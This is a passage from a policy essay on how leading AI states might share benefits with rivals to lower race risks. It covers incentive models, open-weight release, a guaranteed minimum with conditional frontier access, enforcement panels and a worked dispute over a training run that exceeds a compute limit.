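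If the leader shares only when inspectors have verified that the laggard was careful, a reckless laggard gets no share, so the last term disappears and promising about 12% is enough. If inspectors catch corner-cutting only half the time, the leader has to promise about 18%. If the laggard thinks there is only a 50% chance that the leader will keep its promise, every figure doubles.

| Who gets the share | Laggard fully believes the promise | Laggard half believes it |
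|---|---|---|
| Any laggard, careful or not | 37% | 74% |
| Only a laggard verified as careful | 12% | 25% |
| Any laggard not caught cutting corners, with a 50% chance of detection | 18% | 37% |

Unconditional sharing can work, but here the leader has to share three times as much as under a perfectly verified deal. In return, it avoids verification entirely. That could be worthwhile, because the table lists the same share, 37%, for a fully believed promise with no conditions and a half-believed one with patchy inspections. Conditions can themselves make a promise harder to believe, since a giver that judges compliance can always claim to have found a breach.

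A selfish leader would not make the unconditional promise if it loses as much by sharing as the laggard gains, and gets nothing if the laggard wins. With no promise, its expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. If it promises 37% unconditionally, it wins safely 57% of the time but keeps only 63% of the prize, which lowers its expected payoff to 0.36. The verified deal leaves it with 0.50, so it would offer that instead. The unconditional promise becomes better for the leader than making no promise once sharing means giving up less than about 90% of what the laggard gains. That condition seems easy to meet for a medical discovery, which the leader can share while losing little, and harder for chips.

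The required share falls to about 27% if both countries promise that the winner will hand over that share of its prize, because winning is then worth less to the laggard as well. This is another reason to get companies and states to sign something like the Windfall Clause before anyone knows who will win.

But unconditional promises are better at deterring wild gambles than small cuts to testing. In the example, if cutting corners left the laggard's system 85% safe instead of 75%, the unconditional share needed to deter it would rise to 68%. A laggard convinced that its shortcuts did not reduce safety at all would need 100%, meaning that it would have to do as well by losing as by winning. The verified deal would still deter such a laggard with a 33% share. Unconditional promises therefore do little to restrain a government that trusts its own engineers too much.

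Free-riding explains much of the extra cost of unconditional sharing. The leader pays laggards that cut corners as well as those that didn't, and if it shares with every country, it also pays those that never raced. If three laggards each held out for 37% of the prize, their shares would add up to more than the whole prize.

### The argument from abundance

These percentages measure value, and value may not be proportional to money. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has built an argument on this difference. In a talk, Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, considered what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times its present resources. Fighting over them would look foolish, because cooperation would be a safer way to end up much better off. (The title alludes to Pareto improvements, changes that make somebody better off and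 nobody worse off.)

If two rivals are equally rich today, and every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same amount to each, a small share can be worth a lot to the loser. In a world a thousand times richer, a winner that kept nearly everything would have about 2,000 times what it has today, or 3.3 tenfold steps. A loser that received 0.8% of the total would have about 16 times what it has today, or 1.2 steps, which is worth 37% as much as the winner's gain. Under these assumptions, the leader could meet the unconditional requirement by giving away less than a hundredth of the world's resources, and could do the same for several rivals.

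The calculation treats a disaster as a return to today's standard of living. If a disaster would kill people, the loser's share looks even better by comparison.

This is probably the best case for unconditional sharing as a safety measure, but it depends on what the rivals are fighting about. Only one country can be first, however large the economy grows, and a country sixteen times richer than before may still be unable to defend itself against the winner. Drexler (2024), in an article also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, accepts that competition for resources is only one cause of conflict, and that the prospect of abundance can change incentives only if people understand it in advance. A leading country that promises a share of future wealth has to persuade its rival that the wealth will exist and that the rival will still be independent when it arrives.

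### Why money and technology have different effects

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a leader that compensates a laggard, with cash or older discoveries, for staying out of a race to "transformative AI", a breakthrough that would give the first to reach it a lasting advantage. Cash leaves the laggard's technology unchanged, which is a safety advantage but can also undermine the payments.

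If the leader pays in cash, its lead keeps growing until the laggard can no longer threaten to rejoin the race. The leader then has no reason to go on paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would restart its programme shortly before that point. The leader, expecting this, would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the deal collapses before it begins. This happens in only some of the paper's cases, chiefly when ordinary discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is a long way off.

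If the leader instead shares one old discovery for each new one it makes, the gap stays constant and so does the laggard's threat. Whether both sides cooperate depends heavily on the size of the gap. In one of the paper's numerical examples, they cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race, and with a gap of three, the leader prefers to stop sharing.

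These deals are conditional, because the leader stops sharing if the laggard resumes research. Yet some of them hold even when the leader can't observe secret research, because a laggard that already receives free technology gains little from a hidden project if the breakthrough is distant or accidents would do serious damage. Verification may therefore matter less than the worked example suggests. The problem with cash is worse for an unconditional promise, since a leader that has won outright has no selfish reason to pay anyone.

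Money that arrives during the AI race can also do harm, because a government that receives cash for hospitals can move its own health budget into chips. The safest form of unconditional money is a claim that pays out after the race, when it can no longer help anyone compete.

Shared technology affects the race more directly, and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, show how hard that effect is to predict. In their model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time and decide in each period whether to deploy it. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands better. Choosing the powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well. A state that reaches the top level of knowledge can deploy without risk, which gives states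 a reason to wait.

Lower enmity never increases the risk in this model. This result agrees with Armstrong and colleagues and supports promises to share money. Closing the technological gap can raise or lower the risk. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard's inferior technology has little chance of working, the laggard waits. If it then catches up, it starts to deploy, and the risk rises. Dennis and colleagues also worry that a gift of technology could draw a state into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

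When enmity is high and the inferior technology might well work, the laggard gambles while it is still behind. Catching up would let it reach the same level of performance more safely, so giving it technology lowers the risk in this case. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who is just far enough back to need a shortcut. But they don't recommend that other countries adjust the gaps between great powers, and they think reducing enmity may be more effective.

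Even sharing safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one of the paper's examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of a disaster at each attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader does too. Sharing a discovery that cut the chance from 21% to just under 17% would make each attempt safer, but the states would make more attempts at the most powerful level and the total risk would rise.

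This effect weakens when enmity is high, because bitter rivals would deploy the dangerous version anyway. So the two kinds of sharing can interfere with each other. If promises of money make rivals less hostile, a safety discovery has to be larger before sharing it helps. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait until they can reduce the danger substantially, or make a weaker version safer so that states choose it instead.

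No one has fitted these models to an actual AI race, and an enmity of 0.3 doesn't correspond to anything a diplomat could measure. Lower enmity helps in both models, and that shared result is more persuasive than any particular threshold. But the result follows partly from the models' assumptions, since enmity is the main reason to take risks in both.

### Protective tools and goodwill

Unconditional sharing is much simpler to justify when the benefit also protects the giver. The United States shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, because a collision in orbit endangers everybody's satellites. Dennis and colleagues suggest similar treatment for AI that detects outbreaks or defends computer networks. An outbreak detector in a country that has rejected every AI treaty still gives its neighbours an early warning. Withholding the detector to punish that country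 would weaken the giver's own defences.

Some protective tools are difficult to share because they can also be used for attacks. Software that finds flaws in a hospital's network for staff to repair will also find them for a thief. Narrow tools, such as a system that only screens orders for synthetic DNA, are easier to give away than a general model that is good at biology.

Barnett and Scher, of MIRI, are pessimistic about relying on defence at all. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they argue that some technologies, especially biological weapons, look much easier to attack with than to defend against. If they are right, it is still sensible to give outbreak detectors to everyone, but a government couldn't rely on those detectors to contain the consequences of releasing a model that helps people make pathogens.

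A gift of technology can also prevent accidents by sparing the recipient from running its own experiments. Stafford and Trager assume that a laggard takes on no new risk when it uses technology the leader has already tested, because it avoids repeating the leader's mistakes. They point to the IAEA, which passes safety advice from countries with long experience of nuclear power to countries that are just starting. The assumption is reasonable for a finished product that the recipient uses as intended, but much less so for a model that the recipient modifies.

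The claims about trust and resentment are plausible but have little evidence. Dennis and colleagues think wider access could make recipients more willing to support the rules that leading states propose. By contrast, a country that loses its garment factories to automation and gets nothing in return has little reason to spend money catching chip smugglers for a rich country.

A gift might not change the recipient's mind. The recipient could accept the money, feel slightly less resentment towards the giver and still ignore the smugglers. The ozone fund did earn goodwill, but it paid for specific work, so it is better evidence for fair conditions than for unconditional sharing. Goodwill would also have to survive changes of government on both sides. It seems wise to treat goodwill as a welcome side effect of sharing for reasons of justice, and not to count on it for safety.

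### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are already a form of unconditional sharing on a large scale. Anyone with suitable hardware can use one, whatever agreements their government has signed. The licence may forbid some uses, but the developer has no practical way to enforce it against someone who keeps the file and ignores the terms. Releasing a model this way gives away capability, and is closer to power-sharing than offering a cheap subscription.

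*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the sharing of benefits and power among the main advantages of open-weight models. Communities can adapt a model to a language that commercial developers neglect, run it where the internet is unreliable, and keep medical records on their own premises. Outside researchers can examine the model directly, and defenders can use it on their own networks without depending on a foreign supplier. The framework comes from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models and so has a stake in the answer.

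They also acknowledge the dangers of releasing a model. The developer can't recall it or see who is using it, and a malicious user can train the safeguards away and pass the altered copy to others. Well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards by accident, because further training on harmless data sometimes erodes them. If the developer finds a flaw and corrects it, the correction reaches only those who choose to install it.

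Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, since running and modifying these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. If they are right, lone criminals are less of a concern, but the argument from justice is weaker, because the same requirements keep a poor country's health ministry from using the models. Making the models free to download may therefore help a hostile intelligence service more than a rural clinic.

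Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk. They leave loss of control off their list of risks because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Barnett and Scher expect that open release of highly capable models would drastically increase the risk of large-scale attacks. The two positions are compatible if the first describes most models so far and the second describes stronger ones to come. The practical question is when models become too dangerous to release openly, and according to Tse and colleagues, nobody has yet set out risk thresholds designed for open-weight models. They recommend acting on warning signs earlier than a closed developer would, because an open release cannot be reversed.

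The best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, although Tse and colleagues write that open-weight models' abilities are increasingly at the frontier. The lag provides a safety margin. For example, if a closed developer discovers that its model can break into a common type of server, software companies can work on fixing those servers before anyone can download a model that does the same. They can fix less as the lag gets shorter.

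The lag also limits how long a condition on model access can last. If open models are, say, eight months behind, a state that rejects the leader's terms can get a model as good as the leader's current one for free in eight months, so the leader is offering only a head start. Suppose, as in the earlier incentive model, that frontier access is worth 10 and compliance takes away 4, for a net value of 6. A state with an open model worth 7 would then refuse, even if it trusts the leader completely.

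Free models could weaken the conditions a leading state can set on software but strengthen those it can set on chips. A country needs chips to run the models it downloads, so good open models can make chips more valuable to a country that has few of them. Open weights therefore protect a country from being cut off by a model provider, but not from pressure by a chip supplier.

Open models have an uncertain effect on the race. If losers can soon download something close to the winner's model, winning is worth less, which lowers enmity. But open models also give new teams a starting point. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk of disaster depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. If openness cut enmity from 0.8 to 0.5 but raised the number of teams from two to four, that product would rise from 1.6 to 2 and, with µ = 1, the risk would rise from 37.5%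 to 50%. The high cost of training should keep the number of new frontier teams small, so the number of teams could grow by much less than in this example. A promise of money lowers enmity without adding teams.

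## Can one arrangement serve both justice and safety?

A giver that wants both justice and safety could divide the benefits in two. Everyone would get a guaranteed minimum of cash, medicines, low-risk AI applications and digital infrastructure, whatever their government did. Frontier models and large-scale compute would go only to states that complied with safety rules. The minimum would meet the strongest claims of need, and the conditional benefits would give governments a reason to comply.

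Zeng and colleagues recommend something close to this split. They want AI development funds to run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, but they want only "controlled" flows of compute and algorithms across borders.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and access to them, "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Redistribution fits easily into a guaranteed minimum, and non-proliferation is the reason to hold some things back. Technology transfer could fall into the guaranteed minimum or the part held back, since it covers everything from teaching nurses to use a diagnostic app to supplying a training cluster.

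"Under conditions of safety" could mean that a benefit must be safe to share, or that a state must behave safely before it gets anything. Only the first meaning is compatible with a guaranteed minimum.

Participants in a 2025 workshop at the Oxford Martin School, who also contributed to the framework, made more specific proposals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) describes a public store of datasets, models and programming interfaces, modelled on India's digital payments system. India could host the first hub on its state supercomputers and give partner countries computing credits. Patent pools, which helped to spread life-saving medicines, could also help to spread AI techniques.

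Most of the plan belongs in the minimum. But under the plan, governments would also commit to open-weight models, which is compatible with non-proliferation only if the models are too weak to be dangerous, so somebody would have to set a limit on their capabilities.

### What each benefit's hazards justify

Cash can't help anyone design a pathogen, but a government with an AI programme could spend it on chips. The giver can reasonably insist that payments to such a state go to households or audited projects. It has no such reason to demand a limit on AI training from a country that trains no AI models. But Dennis and colleagues point out that paying households directly would mean outsiders decide how to allocate resources inside another country.

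Cables, mobile towers and power lines pose so little AI-related danger that ordinary checks on contractors are enough. But this infrastructure has to reach rural areas as well as cities. One study in sub-Saharan Africa found that 47% of city residents were online, compared with only 12% of rural residents. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* adds that the obstacles go well beyond access, so the minimum would also have to include education and help for local businesses.

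A vaccine developed with AI needs the same quality checks as any other vaccine, and none of them concerns the recipient's AI policy.

Narrow applications, such as software that recognises crop diseases, mostly belong in the minimum as well. But some are dangerous. O'Keefe worries about frontier models coupled with biological design tools, which are themselves narrow. A giver should therefore judge each tool by what somebody could do with it.

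*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that access to general-purpose models should become narrower and more conditional as their capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. Anyone could use a deliberately limited model for learning, even anonymously. Researchers would have to register and identify themselves to use a stronger one, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models. The paper also warns against restricting harmless systems because of worries about frontier ones.

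These conditions apply to users, while most treaty proposals place conditions on states. A cancer institute could pass the vetting even if its government had rejected a compute limit. A giver that excluded the institute anyway would be using the institute's patients to bargain with the government.

Price can also exclude people. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its API cost about $18 a month, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices have been falling quickly, but subsidised use of weaker models would still be a valuable part of the minimum.

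A provider can make frontier access less dangerous without refusing it by offering a model one generation behind its best, filtering the answers, or limiting how many copies a customer runs at once. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes an arrangement in which licensed organisations in participating countries would adapt a centrally hosted model and offer it to local users. That would justify security rules for the licensed organisations and give local firms more to do than resell a foreign product.

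Large-scale compute needs stricter conditions because its user can train new models. Cloud computing is safer to share than chips, since the provider can adjust or withdraw it. Customers who rent ready-made tools for building applications are also easier to supervise than those who rent the hardware directly and can experiment with new kinds of model. The risk of direct access justifies checking what customers run and limiting the size of their training runs. If chips are shipped abroad, inspectors also need to confirm where they are.

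Model weights fit the conditional part badly because, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses, nobody can recall them after release. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand whether the model is safe in anybody's hands. If it is, the weights can go in the unconditional minimum, but a government's signature on a treaty won't make an unsafe model safe.

| Benefit | Main hazard | Conditions the hazard justifies | Part of the design |
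|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | A state with an AI programme buys chips | In such states, payment to households or audited projects | Minimum |
| Digital infrastructure | Very little | Ordinary checks on contractors | Minimum |
| Medicines | Faulty products | Ordinary quality checks | Minimum |
| Narrow applications | A few could help to make weapons | Vetting of users for those few | Mostly minimum |
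| Weaker general models | Limited misuse | Registration and terms of use for the stronger ones | Minimum |
| Hosted frontier models | Serious misuse | Vetted users, monitoring, filters | Conditional |
| Large-scale compute | Training of a dangerous model | Size limits, workload checks, inspections | Conditional |
| Model weights | Permanent spread of a dangerous model | Testing before any release | Minimum if safe, otherwise not shared |

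States could begin providing much of the minimum without a treaty. Dennis and colleagues suggest that leading states start by funding digital infrastructure and applications for health, farming and public services. They could offer prizes, or promise in advance to buy a useful product if somebody develops it. *Voice and Access in AI* recommends internet connections and AI education as early steps, along with stronger regional bodies to represent countries that have little say.

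Such projects could also build trust before governments attempt a larger bargain, but the sums so far are tiny. The United States' Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, for example, involved a pledge of $100 million, or about 14 cents for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty.

### How generous can the minimum be?

A country gets the minimum whether or not it joins, so only the conditional benefits give it a reason to join. In the earlier incentive example, where complying cost 4 and the country thought there was a 70% chance that the giver would keep its promise, those benefits had to be worth about 8.6.

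Suppose the giver has a budget of 100, and the value of any spending to the country is its square root, so that four times as much money is worth twice as much. If the whole budget is conditional, it is worth 10 and the country joins. Now let the giver guarantee an amount F and make the rest conditional. If the two parts are interchangeable, as two payments of cash would be, joining adds only

√100 − √F,

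and the country refuses once F exceeds about 2. If the two parts meet separate needs, as medicines and compute do, the conditional part is worth

√(100 − F),

and F can rise to about 26. The giver can afford a much more generous minimum when it doesn't substitute for the conditional benefits. That is a reason not to pay all of it in cash, especially if the recipient could buy chips from a rival supplier.

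Even then, a generous minimum makes cheating more tempting. With F at about 26, inspectors would have to catch a cheat two-thirds of the time, compared with 57% when the whole budget was conditional. The exact numbers depend on the assumed square root, but any guaranteed spending from a fixed budget leaves less to offer as a reward.

A small unconditional minimum has the opposite fault. If it covers vaccines and a few mobile towers, but hospitals rely on an AI model shared only with countries that accept the treaty, a country still can't refuse the treaty without harming its patients. The complaint of coercion therefore remains almost as strong. Even a generous minimum wouldn't satisfy a country that used to buy chips freely, because refusing would still cut off its supply.

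It seems best to set the minimum by what people are owed and which services they can't do without, and to strengthen the incentive by other means. Givers could pay the costs of compliance, as the ozone fund did, so that a smaller reward would be enough. They also have a selfish reason to pay. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares AI misuse in poorer countries to biosafety failures there, which also threaten rich countries.

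The conflict between justice and safety is mild for a poor country without an AI programme, which needs little reward for complying. It is also mild for a rich rival near the frontier, which has little use for subsidised clinics. The hard cases are middle-income countries, such as India, that have many poor people and enough engineers and chips to matter for safety.

### What should survive a broken deal?

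O'Keefe wants benefits to empower recipients and still be robust if a recipient defects. These aims conflict only for some benefits. A state that leaves the agreement can keep its fibre-optic cables without endangering anyone, while the provider of a hosted model can end that state's access. A sensible rule is to share benefits permanently unless they are dangerous, and to keep the dangerous ones revocable.

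Skilled people are an awkward exception because engineers trained with foreign help make a country more independent for decades, but could later work on a forbidden project. They can't do much at the frontier without a lot of compute, though, so the state providing the help can control the compute and still let the engineers be trained.

Recipients have the reverse worry, that the provider will defect. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from the G7's network of think tanks, notes that wars and natural disasters could also interrupt access. It recommends binding access rights, continuity clauses and jointly governed infrastructure, and favours small, efficient models. If a foreign provider switches off a better model, a clinic can keep working with a small one on its own computers, provided somebody has tested it in advance.

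### Limits on the provider

A provider that can interpret the rules, judge breaches and cut off access on its own has leverage over recipients even if every rule is reasonable. Recipients therefore need a share in writing the rules, which they seldom have at present. Among seven recent international AI governance initiatives outside the UN, only the G7 countries belonged to all seven, and 118 countries belonged to none. Being present at the drafting would help, but recipients also need votes on later changes to the limits.

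The provider should accept the same inspections and the same limits on dangerous training, and should keep commercial demands out of the minimum. Dennis and colleagues point out that many technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism carried restrictive intellectual property clauses, which made it hard for recipients to adapt green technology to local conditions. A crop model that is offered for free but works only on one company's cloud would create the same kind of problem.

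Before any lasting cut-off, an independent panel should rule on whether a breach occurred. The World Trade Organization offers a precedent. A government that wins a case there normally has to give the loser time to comply before it retaliates, and its retaliation may not exceed the harm it suffered. But in December 2019 the organisation's appeals body lost the ability to hear cases because the United States had blocked appointments to it. A panel on AI benefits would be harder to disable if its members stayed in office until somebody replaced them.

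If thieves are copying a model, the provider must be able to stop them without waiting for a hearing. The rules could allow an immediate suspension of the dangerous use alone, with written reasons. The suspension would lapse after two weeks unless the panel renewed it. The American order of June 2026 would not have met these conditions, because it gave no specific details and led to a shutdown for every customer.

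Notice periods weaken deterrence only slightly. Suppose a deal lasts five years and a state caught cheating keeps its benefits for six months after the ruling. It still loses 90% of their value, so the detection rate needed to deter cheating in the original example rises from 57% to 63%.

Lenient penalties are a bigger problem. If a state forfeits a quarter of the benefits for a first offence, it loses 1.75 and saves 4, so it will cheat even if inspectors always catch it. Penalties should therefore be heavier for more dangerous and more deliberate breaches, and a government that knowingly runs a forbidden project shouldn't get a light penalty just because it is a first offence. A late report or a technician's mistake deserves a much lighter penalty.

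Essential services need separate protection. The parties could list these services, such as hospitals, water systems and benefit payments, when they sign the agreement. Even after a serious breach, the provider would keep them running until a substitute was working, though it could restrict the model to those tasks.

### Making promises believable

All these rules assume that the provider will keep its word. Governments have several ways to make that more likely.

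A track record is the simplest way to make a promise credible. A state that delivers small benefits on time for several years gives others some reason to trust a larger promise, so the early projects in the minimum also help build trust. Phased steps limit what either side can lose. For example, a rival might pause its largest training runs, without dismantling its data centres, while the leader supplied the first year of benefits. If the leader stopped supplying them, the rival could resume training.

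With an escrow account, the leader deposits money with a neutral party, which pays the recipient if the leader breaks the agreement. In the incentive example, the recipient expected to receive 70% of a benefit worth 10. If escrow guaranteed half of the benefit, the recipient would expect 5 + 0.7 × 5 = 8.5 instead of 7. Without escrow, the leader would have to promise about 12 to raise the recipient's expectation to 8.5.

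A treaty ratified by the legislature makes withdrawal more visible and politically harder, but not impossible. International inspectors and other members could check the provider's deliveries as well as the recipient's conduct, and the parties could agree in advance on sanctions for either side.

A decisive technological lead could make all of these devices fail, because each depends on the leader having something to lose by cheating. Suppose a state builds an AI system that multiplies its wealth, invents new weapons and protects it from attack. The state would no longer need partners, so it would not need a reputation for honesty. Even an enormous escrow deposit would be small compared with its new wealth. A rival that kept its data centres could restart its programme and still never catch up. Nobody could enforce the treaty or sanctions against the leader.

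Other states can foresee that the leader might break its promise to share once its lead is decisive, so they may refuse a deal today that would benefit everyone. Delivering benefits early would help a little, because the leader can't easily take back a power grid or a trained workforce. A more direct remedy is to stop the lead from becoming decisive, which requires a binding limit on the leader's own AI training that outsiders can verify. States could also share control of the most powerful systems so that no government could run one alone, but sharing power is difficult for rivals. Nobody has yet worked out how to make a promise that would still bind a state after it had gained a decisive lead.

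### A disputed training run

For example, a middle-income country that joins the agreement might get rural broadband, a tuberculosis-screening tool and cash payments for its poorest households under the minimum. If it complies with the safety rules, it might also get hosted frontier models and a shared data centre with 2,000 advanced chips. Nobody in any member state, including the provider, may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ operations.

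Monitoring software shows that all 2,000 chips were busy for 30 days. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is about 2 × 10²⁴, twice the limit. The laboratory that used the chips says it trained four separate models, each within the limit. The provider suspects that the laboratory split one large run into four.

The provider must send its evidence to the agreement's inspectors. Miotti's draft treaty contains a similar duty to report suspected violations. It also sets up a hotline between leaders and protects whistleblowers, so a technician at the laboratory could report an illegal run without relying on either government's goodwill.

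In the first two weeks, the provider may limit the data centre to small jobs and suspend the laboratory's frontier access, since a frontier model could help the laboratory continue a dangerous project. The provider may not restrict anyone else's access. The country keeps the entire minimum, and its hospitals are unaffected.

Inspectors examine saved copies of the models. There were four runs if each job began from fresh random weights, and one if each job continued from where the previous one stopped. The government may respond to the evidence and bring its own experts. If it refuses to admit inspectors, the restrictions stay in place but don't extend to the minimum.

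**The ruling.** The panel decides within a month and chooses a penalty that fits what it finds.

| Benefit | No breach | Breach hidden from the government by the laboratory | Deliberate breach by the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband, screening tool and cash | Keeps everything | Keeps everything | Keeps everything |
| Hosted frontier models | The laboratory regains access | The laboratory loses access for a year | General access ends after six months' notice; hospitals keep theirs until a substitute works |
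| Shared data centre | Reopens, and the provider replaces the lost computing time | Small jobs only until its security improves | Closes at once |

The government can appeal, and after a deliberate breach it can regain its benefits by ending the project and passing further inspections. The provider can't add demands about trade or United Nations votes.

The harshest outcome would still hurt innocent people. An economics department, for example, would lose frontier access even though its work endangered nobody. That part of the penalty is therefore a bargaining condition, and the provider would have to justify it by pointing to the danger of the government's project and the need to deter others. The provider would not need this justification to close the data centre, because its chips were used in the breach.

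None of these penalties would undo a real breach. Inspectors could watch technicians delete the model and still miss a copy on a drive in somebody's desk. The agreement therefore has to let the provider halt large jobs on the day its software raises the alarm, even though some alarms will be false.
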